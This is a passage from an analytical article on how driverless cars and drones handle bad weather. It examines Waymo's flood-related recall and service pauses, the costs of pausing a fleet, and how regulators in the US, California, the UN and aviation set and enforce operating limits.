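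The recall report clearly supports the view that the San Antonio car failed to act on what it detected. Waymo described the defect as a vehicle that "may slow but not stop" when it detects a "potentially untraversable" flooded lane. A better flood detector would not have helped if the software was going to drive on anyway. But the form's field for the cause of the defect is blank, and Waymo's account omits what the car had estimated about the water, such as its depth, and how certain the estimate was. "Potentially untraversable" might refer to a strong warning that did not stop the car, or to a weak one that the software also produced for harmless puddles.

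The defect applied only to faster roads, and the physics of braking suggests one reason why speed mattered. A car at speed $v$ on a road with friction coefficient $\mu$ needs a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With an assumed wet-road friction of 0.4, that is about 16 metres at 25 mph and 41 metres at 40 mph, before allowing for any delay in recognising the water. At 41 metres, a camera has a shallow view of a reflective surface that hides the road beneath it. If the car waits until it is certain, it may no longer be able to stop in time. If it brakes hard for every puddle, the car behind may hit it.

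Waymo's service-level limits were also incomplete. On the day of the accident, it excluded "additional operating conditions", so its earlier limits must have allowed some conditions that it later considered too risky. Waymo had already acted on flood risk four months earlier, when it stopped its San Francisco service because of a flood warning. It is unclear whether San Antonio had a flood warning on 20 April, or whether Waymo's earlier limits accounted for road speed.

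The interim remedy therefore kept cars away from situations in which they might make the wrong decision, and left fixing the decision itself to the final remedy. This order is reasonable because a company can close a road on its map in an afternoon, whereas new driving software needs testing. But the interim remedy depends on predicting where water will collect, and a car that meets an unpredicted flood still relies on the software that failed in San Antonio.

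Atlanta may have been such a case, but the published accounts do not establish this. The service was running while streets were under water, so either Waymo's limits did not yet exclude those conditions or its weather monitoring did not recognise them in time. The car could have missed the water, or it could have detected the water and driven on, as in San Antonio. Waymo could tell which happened from the car's logs, which only it has, but video taken from outside or from the back seat is not enough. The recall documents describe changes to weather limits and maps, with the final remedy still to come. Engadget instead writes that Waymo had issued a software update to fix the problem before the Atlanta floods, which makes the repeat look like a failed repair.

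The evidence from San Francisco suggests that the control centre acted late. Waymo knew about the storm, had stopped for floods in the same city before, and took part of its fleet out of service. It left the rest running until after cars were stuck in the water. Reducing the fleet puts fewer people at risk but doesn't protect the cars still running. A full stop at 8 a.m. might have prevented the strandings, although the cars would have needed somewhere to go, and any in the middle of a trip would still have been on the road.

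What happened inside the stranded cars is less clear. CBS News described one as disabled, which could mean that water had got into it. The car with the passenger could still move, since remote staff eventually drove it across the lane, so its software had probably stopped it. If so, it stopped as the San Antonio car should have, but in a flooded junction. Stopping is a good fallback if the car does it before reaching the water, since a car that stops in the water strands its passenger and blocks the road.

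Rainfall is also an incomplete measure of flood risk. In the week of the second San Francisco pause, exceptionally high tides, known as king tides, threatened low-lying streets even without rain. That Tuesday, homes in Corte Madera, north of the city, flooded before the heavy rain forecast for the evening, according to WSOC-TV's *King tides could break decades-old records and flood communities on both coasts*. A limit on rainfall alone would have allowed driving there. The constraint would have to include tide, drainage and the slope of the street, or the car would have to measure the water itself.

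### What a pause costs

A driverless fleet that shuts down in every storm is unavailable when some people most need a ride. Waymo's riders lost most of a day's service on 18 November. The second pause fell in Thanksgiving week, when many people travel, and when it began the company gave no restart date, promising only to resume gradually as the weather improved. During the Los Angeles storm, while the robotaxis were parked, Uber offered free rides worth up to $40 to and from emergency shelters.

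Keeping the cars on the road also causes problems, many of them for other people. On 18 November, stopped Waymos blocked traffic at Oak and Cole Streets and on Bayshore Boulevard. Blocked junctions matter more during a flood, when fire engines and repair crews need the road. One reason Waymo gave for the later pause was to keep roads clear for emergency crews.

That decision therefore partly reflected the city's wish for less traffic, not just what the cars could handle. City officials had asked residents to avoid unnecessary travel, and the mayor, Daniel Lurie, had been discussing the forecast with Waymo for days. A log of weather pauses would be a misleading record of the vehicles' technical limits, because it would include days when the cars could have driven safely but the city wanted fewer vehicles on the road.

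The forecast then improved. By Monday, Lurie expected moderate rain and gusts of 30 to 40 mph (13 to 18 m/s), less severe than he had first warned. Such gusts would have kept a Mavic 3 on the ground, but they seldom stop a car. This might seem to show that Waymo had been too cautious, but a decision made on a forecast has to be judged by the risk at the time. Suppose a day without service costs $c$, a day with cars stuck in floodwater costs $L$, and the chance of such a day is $p$. Pausing is the cheaper choice when

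$$pL > c.$$

If, hypothetically, a bad day costs the company 20 times as much as a lost day, it should pause service whenever the chance of a bad day exceeds 5 per cent. When the chance is just above 5 per cent, about 19 in 20 pauses will look unnecessary afterwards.

The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. A company that counts its damaged cars and lost fares, but not the delay to a bus stuck behind one of its taxis, will use too small a value of $L$ and pause too late. This is a reason to give someone other than the operator a say in the limit. However, a mayor bears little of $c$ and may ask for a pause whenever rain is likely.

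Pauses also keep Waymo from collecting evidence of how its cars handle the weather that prompts them, just as a drone confined to familiar weather can't collect records of any other. The company can still test in simulation or on a flooded track, and it could pause service in smaller areas for shorter periods. The times of high tides are known years ahead, so closing waterfront streets for a few hours around each one would disrupt much less service than closing the Bay Area. The San Antonio remedy already included changes to the map. However, a region-wide stop is easier to announce and harder to get wrong, which matters a lot when a storm is approaching.

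### Who must declare and enforce a limit

In the flooding case, Waymo set the limits, monitored the weather, decided when to stop, and changed the limits afterwards. NHTSA became involved once there was a defect. US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it and describe a remedy, and in its letter the agency also requires eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. The two recall documents contain no rainfall threshold, list of closed roads or rule for resuming service. Outsiders can confirm that Waymo tightened its weather limits, but not what the limits are or whether the company keeps to them.

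A recall may also fail to fix the problem. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether an earlier Waymo software update had stopped the company's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to the Straits Times article *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

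California's 2018 rules for driverless cars required more in advance. Manufacturers had to declare an ODD and identify common conditions in which the cars could not drive reliably, such as snow, fog, black ice and wet roads. The state can also impose limits itself. In November 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways after cars repeatedly entered construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways across the country. Waymo itself decided on the weather pauses that month, in consultation with the city.

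Countries that apply the United Nations' vehicle regulations have a more detailed scheme for automated systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver remains available. Under Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, the manufacturer must describe the conditions in which the system works, and an approval authority checks the description and tests the car. The car must ask the driver to take over in inclement weather. If the driver does not respond within ten seconds, the car may begin a manoeuvre to minimise risk, such as slowing to a stop. The regulation sets no maximum wind or minimum temperature, so the manufacturer must choose and justify those figures.

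This scheme would not have helped the empty car in San Antonio, which had no driver to take over. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that covers driverless vehicles. It requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

In aviation, the division of duties is older. The manufacturer proposes operating limits, the authority approves them as part of certification, and the operator and pilot must obey the limits in the flight manual. Under EASA's guidance on machine learning, the applicant should also define an ODD for the ML constituent, monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which performance is guaranteed, and tell users when they do not. The guidance is a concept paper rather than a binding regulation. Only its proposed Issue 03 covers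 reinforcement learning, so the guidance for a wind compensator trained that way is less settled.

American rules for ordinary small drones put most of the responsibility on the pilot. Under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, the pilot must assess the local weather before a flight, have at least 3 statute miles (4.8 kilometres) of visibility, and keep the drone well clear of clouds. Part 107 sets no wind or temperature limits. Those come from the manufacturer's manual, so whether a pilot flies in a 13 m/s wind depends mainly on whether they have read the manual. For routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, which delivery companies need, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a separate Part 108 in August 2025. Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted standards instead of getting traditional certification for each design.

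The most explicit weather requirements are in the FAA's criteria for certifying particular delivery drones, including Matternet's M2, which it approved in 2022. The applicant must specify the weather in which the drone will fly, and the drone must withstand any rain, snow or icing this includes. If the applicant excludes any of these conditions, it must prohibit flight into them where they are known to exist. It must also either set limits that prevent the drone from entering them by accident, or give the operator a means of detecting them and show that the drone can avoid or leave them. Test flights must cover the range of wind and outside air temperature in which the drone will operate, and the resulting limits go into the flight manual.
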